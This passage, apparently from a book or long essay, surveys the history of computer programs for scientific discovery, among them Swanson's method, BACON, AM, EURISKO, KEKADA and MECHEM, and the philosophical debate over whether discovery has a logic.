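In his fish oil work, Swanson used software only to search databases. He read the papers himself, noticed the shared terms, judged the direction of each effect, and decided that the idea was worth publishing. King concludes that hypotheses can sit unnoticed in the literature because nobody can read all of it. That is true, but Swanson's example needed only a few dozen papers, which one person could easily have read. The obstacle was that nobody had a reason to read both sets.

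In the 1990s Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser turned part of this work into a program, Arrowsmith. In its simplest use, a person enters two subjects, such as migraine and magnesium. The program collects the words in the titles of papers on each subject, removes uninformative common words, and lists the words that appear in both sets of titles. The person then reads pairs of titles to see whether any shared word marks a real connection. The person proposes the link, and the program helps find reasons for it.

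Starting from one subject and looking for the other is much harder. If a disease is linked to 100 intermediate terms, and each of those is linked to 100 substances, there are 10,000 chains to consider, almost all of them trivial, already known or false. In 1996 Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay, who was also first author of the DENDRAL book, tried this for Raynaud's with statistics on how often words appear. Blood viscosity and the other intermediate terms ranked high in their lists, but a person still had to pick them out.

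Later researchers often tested their own programs on the same two examples. When designers already know the answer is fish oil, they can adjust a program until it succeeds. Such a rediscovery is a weak test of whether the program could find anything new, and this remains a problem for the language models that now read papers and propose hypotheses.

### Three kinds of contribution

PROSPECTOR, MOLGEN and Swanson's method each did one part of a scientist's work and left the rest to people.

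| | PROSPECTOR | MOLGEN | Swanson's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | weighs evidence for a hypothesis on a list | plans an experiment | proposes a link that nobody has stated |
| Who supplied the hypothesis or goal | the specialists who wrote the deposit models | the biologist | Swanson, from his reading |
| What could not come out of it | a type of deposit with no model | a technique missing from its stored knowledge | a link through an effect that nobody had published |
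| What shows that it was wrong | a barren drill hole | a failed experiment | a trial with no benefit |

Swanson's method comes closest to what most people mean by discovery, because it produces a claim about the world that nobody had listed in advance. It also used a computer the least. PROSPECTOR automated much more of its work, but it could only determine whether a site matched a model that someone had written.

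Each had a strength that another lacked. PROSPECTOR attached a probability to its hypothesis, while Swanson's method relied on a reader's judgement to tell good chains from bad ones. A likelihood ratio for each link would have helped, but nobody had the figures. Swanson's proposals also needed someone to design a trial, and the choice of patients, dose and magnesium compound turned out to affect the result. MOLGEN could make choices of that sort for laboratory experiments, but it had no means of judging the goals it was given.

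## Can a program find laws and concepts by itself?

The programs in geology, biology and medicine worked with concepts that specialists already used. In the late 1970s, some researchers tried to write programs that relied less on such concepts. Herbert Simon and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote programs that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program that defined new mathematical concepts and rated how much each deserved further work.

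### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs by Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, and the first version dates from 1978. The name refers to Francis Bacon, the philosopher who wanted scientists to build up laws from observations. The program takes a table of measurements and makes new columns out of the old ones. Its main heuristics are simple:

- If a column has the same value in every row, propose that as a law.
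- If two columns rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one column rises while another falls, multiply them.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit the Sun (P). The table gives D as a multiple of the Earth's distance and P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.2408 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
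| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides them. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two columns and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again and gets D³/P², which is constant. (The constant is 1 only because of the units.)

The last column isn't perfectly constant, so the program also needs a tolerance, which people have to set. If it is too tight, the program misses the law, and if it is too loose, the program accepts a false one.

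A law should also hold for planets outside the table. Astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, after Kepler published his law in 1619. It is 19.19 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the law gives a period of about 84 years, which is right.

In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, roughly follow the formula 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, now known as the Titius–Bode rule. It gives 1.0 for the Earth and 5.2 for Jupiter, and it came close for Uranus. But it gives 38.8 for Neptune, whose actual distance is 30.1. A formula can fit a short table by chance, and BACON's heuristics provide no way to distinguish such a fit from a law.

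### What people gave BACON

People gave BACON the two columns of clean numbers and the assumption that some law connected them. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020) says that a later version, BACON.4, had the same help on its test problems, where every variable mattered and the data had no measurement error.

Giving the program a planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) helped it a great deal. If the law must be a power of D times a power of P, with whole-number exponents from -3 to 3, there are only 24 possible expressions, counting an expression and its reciprocal as one. A program could try them all without any heuristics. Kepler had been looking for patterns in the planets' orbits since the 1590s, and he did not know in advance which quantities to compare or whether a simple law existed. Philosophers have objected that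 choosing the quantities is the real discovery.

Later programs needed less of this help. Coley and colleagues mention FAHRENHEIT, which could find laws that change from one range of values to another, and ABACUS, which could cope with noise and irrelevant measurements.

### Constants that become new quantities

BACON could also use the constants it found as data. For a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature, pressure rises as volume falls, so the program multiplies them and gets a constant. Repeating this at other temperatures gives a different constant each time. For one mole of gas (a standard number of molecules), the product in litre-atmospheres is 22.4 at 0 °C, 24.1 at 20 °C and 30.6 at 100 °C. These numbers lie on a straight line, so a further heuristic for straight lines gives

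pressure × volume = 0.082 × (temperature + 273).

The 273 comes from the data. It marks absolute zero, at −273 °C, although the program has no idea of what temperature is.

BACON.4 went further towards finding concepts. Some columns of data contain names, such as "water" or "glass", which a program can't multiply. BACON.4 could infer a number for each named thing from the measurements. This is useful for Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another. The sine of the angle at which the light arrives, divided by the sine of the angle at which it leaves, is constant for each pair of materials.

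| Light passes from | Into | Ratio of sines |
|---|---|---|
| air | water | 1.33 |
| air | glass | 1.50 |
| water | glass | 1.13 |

If air gets the number 1, then water must get 1.33 and glass 1.50. The third row tests these numbers, because 1.50 divided by 1.33 is 1.13, which matches the measurement. They are the refractive indices that physicists use. The table did not contain them, so BACON.4 went further than Meta-DENDRAL, whose rules could only combine fixed features. However, BACON.4's designers had built in the idea that a named thing may have a hidden number. Someone also had to think of entering sines, since none of these heuristics would convert an angle into its sine.

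According to Coley and colleagues, the laws that BACON.4 rediscovered in this way include Ohm's law of electric current, Archimedes' law of displacement, Black's law of specific heat, the law of gravitation and conservation of momentum.

STAHL, by Żytkow and Simon, looked for the components of substances instead of numerical laws. If A, B and C react to give B and D, it inferred that D consists of A and C. If the input is that heating the red powder then called calx of mercury gives mercury and oxygen, the rule makes the calx a compound, as Lavoisier thought. Chemists before Lavoisier believed that a burning metal gives off a substance called phlogiston and leaves a calx behind. If someone enters the reaction that way, the same rule makes the metal the compound. The logic is sound in both cases, but the answer depends on how a person described the experiment.

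### AM: from sets to prime numbers

Lenat's doctoral thesis *AM* (1976) describes a program of the same name that had no data or target. The program started with about 250 heuristics and 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and joining two collections. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples and worth, and most of the slots were empty at the start.

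AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as "fill in examples of sets", and always did the one with the highest priority. A task's priority, which could be as high as 1,000, depended on the reasons in its favour. AM measured interest by a concept's worth, which fell slowly with time and rose when something interesting happened to the concept. People had written the rules for what counted as interesting. Under one rule, for example, if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a weaker version of it may be more interesting.

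Lenat printed the tasks from one good run. The main steps were as follows.

1. AM looked for collections that were equal and found very few. It weakened the test, and one weaker version was "has the same number of members".
2. It then looked for a standard form for collections of the same size, and got one by replacing every member with the symbol T. Every collection of three became (T T T). Lenat renamed these standard forms "numbers".
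3. Joining (T T) to (T T T) gave (T T T T T), which is addition. Replacing each T in one collection with a copy of another collection gave multiplication.
4. AM ran multiplication backwards, to find every way to write a number as a product, and from this it defined a number's divisors.
5. It sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found plenty with two divisors, and it raised the worth of this group, which is the prime numbers.

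AM then looked at ways of writing numbers as products of primes. For example, 12 is 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3, but only the last uses primes alone. AM found exactly one such product for each number it tried, and Lenat named this pattern the unique factorization theorem. AM could not prove anything, so it had only found a pattern in examples.

Such patterns can be false. AM produced the conjecture that when two numbers multiply to a perfect square, both "always seem to be squares". But 2 × 8 = 16, and neither 2 nor 8 is a square. From then on, AM treated pairs of numbers whose product is a square and pairs of squares as the same concept, and Lenat wrote that this did no harm.

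The result people mention most often is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach raised the question in 1742, and the conjecture was still unproved in 1976. AM listed ways to write even numbers as sums and found that each number had at least one sum made up entirely of primes. Lenat named this "Goldbach's conjecture". But in the printed task list, these sums can have any number of terms, which makes the claim trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s (8 = 2 + 2 + 2 + 2). The claim is Goldbach's conjecture only if the sums have two terms, as one of Lenat's footnotes assumes. A person who already knew the conjecture would recognise it here, but AM could not tell the trivial claim from the famous one.

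### How much AM found

*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. Lenat's thesis gives a more modest count of about 200 new concepts, of which about 130 were reasonable to look at and about two dozen were significant. Another sixty or seventy were what Lenat called "real losers", including the set of even primes, which has one member. AM also spent a long time applying the operation "combine two operations" to itself.

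Lenat credited AM with two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection". One insight concerned numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat thought the idea was a waste of time, but AM's rules kept producing good reasons to continue. AM found a pattern in the prime factors of these numbers, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them by hand. The Indian mathematician Ramanujan had already defined the same numbers in 1915.

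Lenat described the runs as completely unguided, but in the printed run the program prompted the user for help, and the user supplied faster methods for square roots, divisors and listing products. One of AM's rules also raised the priority of tasks about anything the user had recently mentioned. People contributed most through the heuristics, which Lenat had taken from the way mathematicians work and called "compiled hindsight". For example, once the program has divisors, a rule telling it to look for cases with extreme values leads directly to primes.

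Experiments showed that AM did not depend on fine tuning. Changing many of its numbers made less difference than Lenat had expected, but removing a key concept such as equality made a big difference. When Lenat added about two dozen concepts from geometry, AM defined congruent and similar triangles. It stopped after a few levels in every subject, which Lenat blamed on its inability to find new heuristics for the new concepts.

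### The dispute over how AM worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a paper also called *AM*, used the program as an example of a wider problem in AI, that researchers were building impressive programs without clearly explaining how they worked. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" and argued that Lenat's published account did not match the code. Lenat had described a simple loop that picked the top task and applied separate rules to it. But some rules seemed to be mixed in with the rest of the program, and others relied on vague conditions, such as two expressions being "structurally similar", that could hide most of the work. Ritchie and Hanna warned that a written theory gains undeserved credibility from a program that doesn't match it. Partridge (1990), also titled *AM*, is a reprint of the paper.

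Lenat accepted much of this criticism. He replied that the control loop was as he had described it, but that the code had only about 150 rules, some of them very large, because he had combined several of the published rules into single blocks. AM is hard to judge if we don't know what its rules did, because we can't tell how much of the path to prime numbers was already in them.

The fuller reply came from Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), and it concerned the programming language. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, and AM made new concepts by changing that code. Two lists are equal, in Lisp, if this test succeeds:

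- their first items are equal, and
- the rest of each list is equal, by the same test.

Deleting the first line leaves code that goes through both lists and checks only that they end together, so it tests whether they have the same length. Deleting the second line instead leaves a test of whether they have the same first item. AM defined both tests, and the first, produced by a small, blind change to the code, led to the idea of number.

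This works because mathematicians' ideas about lists and functions shaped Lisp, so a short Lisp program often means something in mathematics. Lenat had already written in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had a high "hit rate" only because of this relationship. Lenat and Brown conceded that any program writing enough short pieces of Lisp would produce some that an observer could read as important concepts. They found this interesting in itself and suggested looking for other languages with the same property.

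The concession makes AM's results less impressive, but it explains them better than the thesis did. AM's heuristics still mattered because they determined which pieces of code to keep, but much of the mathematics was already in the notation people had chosen. In *Toward Building Science Discovery Machines*, Khalili and Bouchachia (2021) similarly attribute the success of BACON and EURISKO largely to how people had encoded the knowledge.

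Researchers disagreed about whether the field had learned enough from AM. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it worked. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had not led to a line of automated super-mathematicians, but credited Lenat with trying to explain its problems, when most AI projects disappeared after a few good examples. Both have a point, since Lenat and Brown's explanation is convincing but came eight years after the thesis.

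### EURISKO and the winning fleet

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts, like sets or numbers, that it could change. At first this failed because each heuristic was one large piece of Lisp code, and small changes to it almost always produced a useless rule. Lenat then split each heuristic into dozens of small labelled parts, so that changing one part usually gave a rule that made sense. The program could also change the code that controlled it, but Lenat reported that this always caused bugs.

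EURISKO's best-known result came in a 1981 tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so no one could try every design. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave the program a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships.

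EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the difference between winner and loser into a design rule. After 1,300 hours of computing, its fleet had 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured. Most of the other players brought about twenty large ships. In a typical battle, after four exchanges of fire, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. It won the tournament, and the organisers changed the rules for later years.

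One of EURISKO's odder ideas came from an accident in a simulation. A losing fleet's only surviving ship was a lifeboat that the winner's weapons could not hit. EURISKO then made a rule of including one such ship, because a fleet could not lose while one of its ships survived.

Lenat read through the results about every twelve hours, removing rules that looked wrong and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The fleet was new to the players and significant enough to change the game, so it counts as a discovery about *Traveller*. Discovery was unusually easy there because the rulebook described the game's whole world, which no rulebook does for chemistry. EURISKO could therefore test a fleet inside the computer and get a reliable result.

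### KEKADA and surprise

Deepak Kulkarni and Simon built KEKADA (1988) to model how a scientist reacts when an experiment gives an unexpected result. They based it on Hans Krebs's work on how the liver makes urea, which a historian had reconstructed from Krebs's notebooks.

In the early 1930s Krebs and Kurt Henseleit added various substances to thin slices of liver and measured how much urea formed. An amino acid called ornithine, added together with ammonia, gave far more urea than they expected. KEKADA followed the same general path:

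1. It chose a problem, proposed an experiment and set an expectation for the result, based on earlier results.
2. When the result fell outside the expected range, explaining it became the new problem.
3. It tried related substances to see whether they had the same effect. They did not.
4. It varied the amounts. A little ornithine was enough, and the extra urea contained more nitrogen than the ornithine could have supplied.
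5. It concluded that the ornithine was not being used up, and looked for reactions that would return it.

The reactions that Krebs arrived at form a cycle, now called the urea cycle.

- ornithine + ammonia + carbon dioxide → citrulline + water
- citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water
- arginine + water → ornithine + urea

The ornithine used in the first reaction comes back in the last, so a small amount can make urea indefinitely. (Coley and colleagues call KEKADA's subject the Krebs cycle, which is a different set of reactions that Krebs worked out later.)

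KEKADA's experiments were simulated. The program could decide what to do about a surprising result, but people supplied the list of substances to try and the results, which a laboratory of the time could have obtained. Its contribution is a believable account of why Krebs stayed with ornithine. Kulkarni and Simon also argued that Krebs benefited from knowing less chemistry than a specialist, who might have dismissed the right hypothesis as very unlikely.

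### What a rediscovery proves

A rediscovery shows that a particular procedure can get from particular inputs to a known result. This matters because many people thought that finding a law needed inspiration that no procedure could supply. King argues that BACON was important for this reason. Its rediscovery of Kepler's law was useless to astronomers, but it showed that a program could do part of the work of forming a law in explicit steps.

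Rediscovering a known result is weak evidence that a program would find something unknown, because the designers already know the answer, as they did when they tested programs on Swanson's fish oil example. Lenat saw this problem in 1976 and wrote that if a program's author already knew an idea, the heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge". His test was therefore whether a result was new to both the author and the user.

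By that test, AM's numbers with many divisors are better evidence than its primes. Ramanujan had found them first, so AM only rediscovered them, but Lenat had not heard of them and so could not have steered the program towards them. In some ways they are even better evidence than a new result, since a great mathematician had already shown that the idea was worth having.

A rediscovery adds nothing new to the field. Coley and colleagues think it reasonable not to call it a discovery when a program reaches a known conclusion that people have hidden from it. They quote the computer scientist Raúl Valdés-Pérez, who defines scientific discovery as producing "novel, interesting, plausible, and intelligible knowledge". Goldbach's conjecture, as AM's user read it, has all of these qualities except novelty.

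### Results that were new to specialists

Valdés-Pérez wrote the program MECHEM to produce new findings. Chemists often know what goes into a reaction and what comes out, but not the steps in between, because the intermediate substances don't last long enough to measure. MECHEM lists sequences of steps that would account for the overall reaction, starting with the simplest.

For example, ethane and hydrogen can react on a metal surface to give methane: C2H6 + H2 → 2 CH4. Here are two of the ways this could happen, with the metal left out of the notation.

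| Step | One possibility | Another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C2H6 → C2H4 + H2 | C2H6 → 2 CH3 |
| 2 | C2H4 → 2 CH2 | 2 CH3 + 2 H2 → 2 CH4 + 2 H |
| 3 | 2 CH2 + 2 H2 → 2 CH4 | 2 H → H2 |

Both mechanisms add up to the right overall reaction, and so do many others. A chemist who thinks of one that fits the data may stop there. MECHEM continues through the list, and the chemist removes possibilities by adding constraints, much as with CONGEN. Valdés-Pérez published MECHEM's results on this reaction in a chemistry journal in 1994. In 1998 a group of Russian chemists worked with him on another reaction, in which phenylacetylene combines with carbon monoxide, and tested 41 mechanisms generated by the program.

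Like DENDRAL, MECHEM did analysis, but it could still offer chemists explanations they had not considered, which BACON's reruns of famous cases could not. Chemists then had to do experiments to find out which explanations were true.

Mathematics has a similar case in Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s. It compared properties of graphs (points joined by lines, which DENDRAL used to represent molecules) and proposed inequalities that held for every graph it had stored. One was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them. In a chain of four points, for instance, the average distance is 1.67 and the largest such set has two points. This conjecture was new, unlike AM's, which were already famous, and the graph theorist Fan Chung published a proof in 1988.

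### Equation discovery since BACON

BACON's task is now called equation discovery or symbolic regression. Modern programs search a much larger space of formulas, including ones with sines, exponentials and many variables, and they can handle noisy data. Coley and colleagues describe a program by Schmidt and Lipson (2009) that worked from motion-tracking recordings of moving objects. It recovered conservation laws and the formulas, called Hamiltonians and Lagrangians, that physicists use to describe how such systems move.

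Udrescu and Tegmark's AI Feynman combined a neural network with techniques from physics. According to Khalili and Bouchachia, it found all 100 test equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier program had found 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. But people had still chosen the variables and knew that a formula existed.

In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons, then searched for a formula that matched what the network had learned. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation, along with the masses of the planets and moons, which they had not supplied. The masses are hidden numbers, like BACON.4's refractive indices. The researchers did supply Newton's second and third laws of motion, and the assumption that physical laws are the same in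 every place and direction.

Miles Cranmer and colleagues had already used the same approach in 2020 on a simulation of dark matter, the invisible matter whose gravity holds galaxies together. They found a formula for how concentrated the dark matter is in a region, based on the mass of the structures nearby. The finding is modest and describes a simulation, but nobody had known the formula in advance.

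Language models have since made rediscovery an even weaker test. A model trained on physics textbooks can write down Kepler's law from the column labels "distance" and "period" alone. In April 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues published a much more informative test, LLM-SRBench. Some of its 239 problems rearrange known equations into unfamiliar forms, and others add invented terms to scientific models, so the program has to use the data. The best system scored 31.5% for finding a formula of the right form. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so this score is a poor guide to what they could do by the end of 2026.

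## Is there a logic of discovery that a machine could follow?

In 1973, five years before the first version of BACON, Simon argued that the search for a scientific law can follow rules and that some of those rules are better than others. Most philosophers of science at the time thought that no such rules existed, or that studying them should be left to psychologists.

### How an idea arises and why people accept it

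In 1890 the chemist August Kekulé told an audience in Berlin that he had come to think of benzene's six carbons as a ring after dozing by the fire and picturing a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because of the facts it explained, not because of the snake. For example, it explained why they kept finding three isomers of benzene with two identical groups attached, and never a fourth.

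In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the name "context of discovery" to the way someone actually arrives at an idea, and "context of justification" to the reasons for believing it. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, explains that he wanted to separate the actual development of theories from their rational reconstructions, which are orderly versions of the reasoning that other people can check. Reichenbach left the actual development to psychologists and sociologists.

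The idea that insight has no method dates back to at least 1840. That year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, William Whewell wrote that every discovery begins with "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin". Whewell also counted developing and testing the thought as part of the discovery, but later philosophers mostly used the word for the happy thought alone.

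Karl Popper rejected the idea of a logic of discovery most firmly, in a book published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". He thought logic applies only once there is an idea to test.

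Popper claimed that no logical procedure produces new ideas, and that the origin of an idea has no bearing on whether to believe it. DENDRAL challenges both claims. Its generator followed a procedure and produced structures that no chemist had written down, though Popper could reply that a new arrangement of known atoms is hardly a new idea. The challenge to the second claim is stronger, because the generator's complete list was part of the case for DENDRAL's answers. The list supported the claim that no other structure fitted the data, which a chemist who had dreamed of the same molecule could not have made.

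### Abduction

The American philosopher Charles Peirce thought that scientists use a third kind of inference besides deduction and induction, and he called it abduction. Norwood Russell Hanson took up the idea in the 1950s and argued that it was the logic of discovery. His version runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone meets a surprising fact.
2. The fact would not be surprising if a hypothesis of a certain type were true.
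3. So there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type.

The conclusion is that a type of hypothesis is worth pursuing, which is very close to what DENDRAL's planner produced. An ethyl ketone would be expected to give a tall peak at 72, so when the spectrum had one, the program worked out the possible ethyl ketones.

Hanson's main historical example for his scheme was Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that Hanson got the history wrong. Gilbert Harman objected in 1965 that many hypotheses would explain the same fact, so explaining it is not enough to single one out. DENDRAL had this problem too, so it needed a testing stage to rank the candidates.

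A more basic difficulty is that the hypothesis already appears in step 2, before the recommendation in step 3, so someone must have thought of it by then. Hanson's scheme helps a person decide whether an idea is worth pursuing, but leaves Popper's mystery unsolved. Another work called *Scientific Discovery*, a philosophical survey, puts Peirce's account among the "postmortem" procedures, which lay out the reasoning after the discovery.

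A program with a generator can fill this gap, because it produces the list that the hypotheses in step 2 come from. Some philosophers would still say that such a program only selects. Lorenzo Magnani distinguishes selective abduction, in which a doctor picks a diagnosis from the known diseases, from creative abduction, in which someone comes up with a new disease. DENDRAL falls between the two, because nobody had written out its candidates beforehand but its makers had fixed what could count as one. Philosophers still disagree about whether the distinction is sharp or a matter of degree.

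### Simon's reply to Popper

Simon (1977), in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, a reprint of the 1973 paper, begins by remarking that it is odd to write a book on the logic of scientific discovery and deny on page 31 that there is one. If "logic" means a procedure that guarantees a true law, he replies, then discovery has no logic. But people also judge methods by how well they serve a purpose, and they can judge methods of discovery in the same way.

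Simon and the psychologist Kenneth Kotovsky had studied how people find patterns in sequences of letters, and an invented sequence shows the point:

`A K Z R B K Y R C K X R D K W R`

Suppose the letters come in blocks of a fixed length, and that from one block to the next the letter in each place stays the same, moves one forward in the alphabet or moves one back. There are 3 possible rules for blocks of one letter, 9 for blocks of two, 27 for three and 81 for four, so trying them in order could take 120 attempts. A better method first looks for a letter that recurs at regular intervals. K returns every fourth letter, so the blocks probably have four letters, and each place needs at most three checks, or 12 in all. The letter in the first place moves forward, the second stays the same, the third moves back and the fourth stays the same. With blocks of eight letters, the first method could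 take 9,840 attempts and the second 24.

The second method is better, and anyone can work out by how much. This judgement is about how to find a rule, which Popper had put outside logic, and it doesn't depend on the rule being true of letters nobody has seen yet. If the next letter turns out to be Q instead of the E the rule predicts, looking for repeats first was still a sensible way to search. For Simon, whether the pattern would continue was a matter for testing.

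His norms are conditional. Looking for repeated letters helps only with sequences that contain them, so the advice depends on an assumption about the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that real scientific problems are often badly defined, and someone has to specify the range of possible answers before any heuristic can help.

Popper could have accepted most of this, since he denied that a logical method produces new ideas, and Simon offered methods that only improve the odds of discovery. Simon (1995) later conceded in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* that the theory guarantees nothing, and he called science "a gambling game". But he did refute the view that nothing useful can be worked out about how to find hypotheses. Nickles (1998), in *Discovery, logic of*, similarly concludes that a flexible logic of discovery is defensible, though attempts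 to tie it to a single scientific method are still easy to criticize.

### Buchanan's thesis

In 1973 Simon cited Buchanan's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Logics of Scientific Discovery*, completed at Michigan State University in December 1966. The Stanford group, which later called itself the Heuristic Programming Project, listed the thesis among its own memos, directly before Sutherland's first report on the DENDRAL program (Heuristic Programming Project, 1979).

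Philosophers usually took a logic of discovery to be an algorithm for producing hypotheses. Buchanan also examined two weaker ideas. One was a set of criteria for judging whether a hypothesis is reasonable, and the other was a set of rational but fallible methods for forming hypotheses. The second idea anticipates Simon's reply and is also a fair description of the heuristics that Buchanan then spent years collecting from chemists.

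At least one of DENDRAL's builders, Bruce Buchanan, had this question in mind from the start. In 1969 he and the philosopher C. West Churchman published a paper on the design of inductive systems in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Zhang (2022), in *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, quotes Buchanan and Feigenbaum recalling that one early motive for the work was to use AI to understand basic questions in the philosophy of science.

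### Does machine learning vindicate induction?

Popper also denied that scientists reason from observations to general laws at all. In his view, they guess and then try to prove the guess wrong. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Method* (1996) that machine learning had shown Popper was mistaken, since programs now successfully inferred general laws from observations.

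One of his cases was GOLEM, a program that Stephen Muggleton, Ross King and Michael Sternberg applied to proteins. They gave it twelve proteins with known structures, containing 1,612 amino acids, and the properties of each amino acid, such as size and charge. GOLEM produced rules for which amino acids belong to a helix, a common coiled shape. On four other proteins, the rules were right for 81% of the amino acids.

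This is good evidence against the claim that no procedure leads from data to general rules. But if induction means that observations justify a law by themselves, GOLEM gives it little support, because the reason to trust its rules is the result on the four new proteins. That was a test the rules could have failed, which is all Popper asked for. Gillies seems to me right about how rules can arise, but GOLEM doesn't undermine Popper's account of why anyone should believe them.

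Gillies was less impressed by simulations of famous discoveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the point that such a program cannot determine which data are relevant or what form of law to look for. This was partly true of GOLEM too, since its users chose the proteins and the properties.

### The hard part is the representation

BACON found Kepler's third law from a column of distances and a column of periods. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, used BACON as an example of a mistake they thought was common in AI. They argued that researchers wrote the representation by hand, left out how people make sense of raw data, and then mistook the remaining work for the whole of thinking.

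The source of the distances makes their point even stronger. Astronomers recorded the planets' directions as seen from a moving Earth, not their distances from the Sun. These observations fix the planets' relative distances only if the planets go around the Sun, as Copernicus proposed. They did not fix them in Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. A person who types in the distance column has therefore already given BACON the Copernican theory.

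Simon cites an experiment in which four of fourteen college students rediscovered the law from the same numbers, without being told what the numbers represented. He took this as evidence that great discoveries use ordinary problem solving. The result also supports his critics, because if over a quarter of the students could find the law once they had the table, most of what took Kepler so long must have been the work he did before he had it.

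Chalmers and colleagues rejected in advance the natural defence of BACON, that it models one stage of discovery and some other program could supply the table. They argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking "even in principle", because the best way to describe a situation depends on what one is trying to do with it. They described a program, Copycat, that handles both together. Suppose *abc* changes to *abd*, and the task is to change *iijjkk* in the same way. Someone who sees six separate letters will answer *iijjkl*, while someone who sees three pairs will answer *iijjll*, which most people find better. Copycat started with no fixed description of the string and formed the pairs while it looked for the analogy.

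This is an objection in principle to a way of dividing up the work. It implies nothing about machines in general, since the authors proposed a machine as the remedy.

Simon argued that a scientist searches several spaces, including a space of possible representations, and that many first-rate discoveries had to wait for someone to find the right representation. He gave differential equations as an example. Buchanan similarly argued, in *Creativity at the Metalevel* (2001) and *An AI Model of Creativity* (2008), that a creative program must be able to reason about its own framework and change it. The DENDRAL group had hoped in 1971 that a program above Meta-DENDRAL would do something similar.

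The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a further objection in 1985. He argued that a program searching for representations can never arrive at a really new concept, because it must write them in a language that people chose. This limit was severe for Meta-DENDRAL, which had three features for each atom, but it becomes much weaker as the language gets richer. A general programming language can express any procedure that a computer can carry out, and AM got from lists to numbers by altering short pieces of Lisp. Such a language can nearly always express the right concept, so the difficulty is searching for it among an enormous number of useless ones. People also build new concepts with a brain and a language that they did not design.

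*Computer Models of Creativity*, by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, has useful terms for the difference. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Exploratory creativity searches an accepted style of thinking, as DENDRAL did. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, which allows ideas that were impossible before. The programs of the 1970s and 1980s did little or nothing of the third kind, but this is evidence only about those programs, not about machines in general.

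### Finding the problem

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought that Simon had left out the creative part altogether. He based this view on a study of art students in Chicago that he and Jacob Getzels published as a book in 1976. They asked about thirty students to choose objects from a table and draw them. Some students picked a few objects, arranged them quickly and spent the rest of the time drawing. Others handled many objects and kept changing the arrangement after they had begun to draw. Judges who did not know how the students had worked found the second group's drawings more original, and some years later that group tended to do better as artists.

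The two men argued about it in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology* in 1988, and Csikszentmihalyi called his last reply "Solving a problem is not finding a new one". The objection fits the programs well, because a person had decided that the motion of the planets was worth explaining, and BACON would have run the same search on a table of telephone numbers.

Simon thought that people find problems by the same sort of process they use to solve them. In his 1995 paper, he advises scientists to choose problems whose answers someone would care about and for which they have some idea of the first steps. He adds that it helps to have a "secret weapon", such as an instrument that rivals lack. Surprises are another source of problems, and he suggests finding out how far the surprising effect extends and then looking for its cause. KEKADA did this in simulation when ornithine produced more urea than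 expected, and it moved on to a question that nobody had given it.

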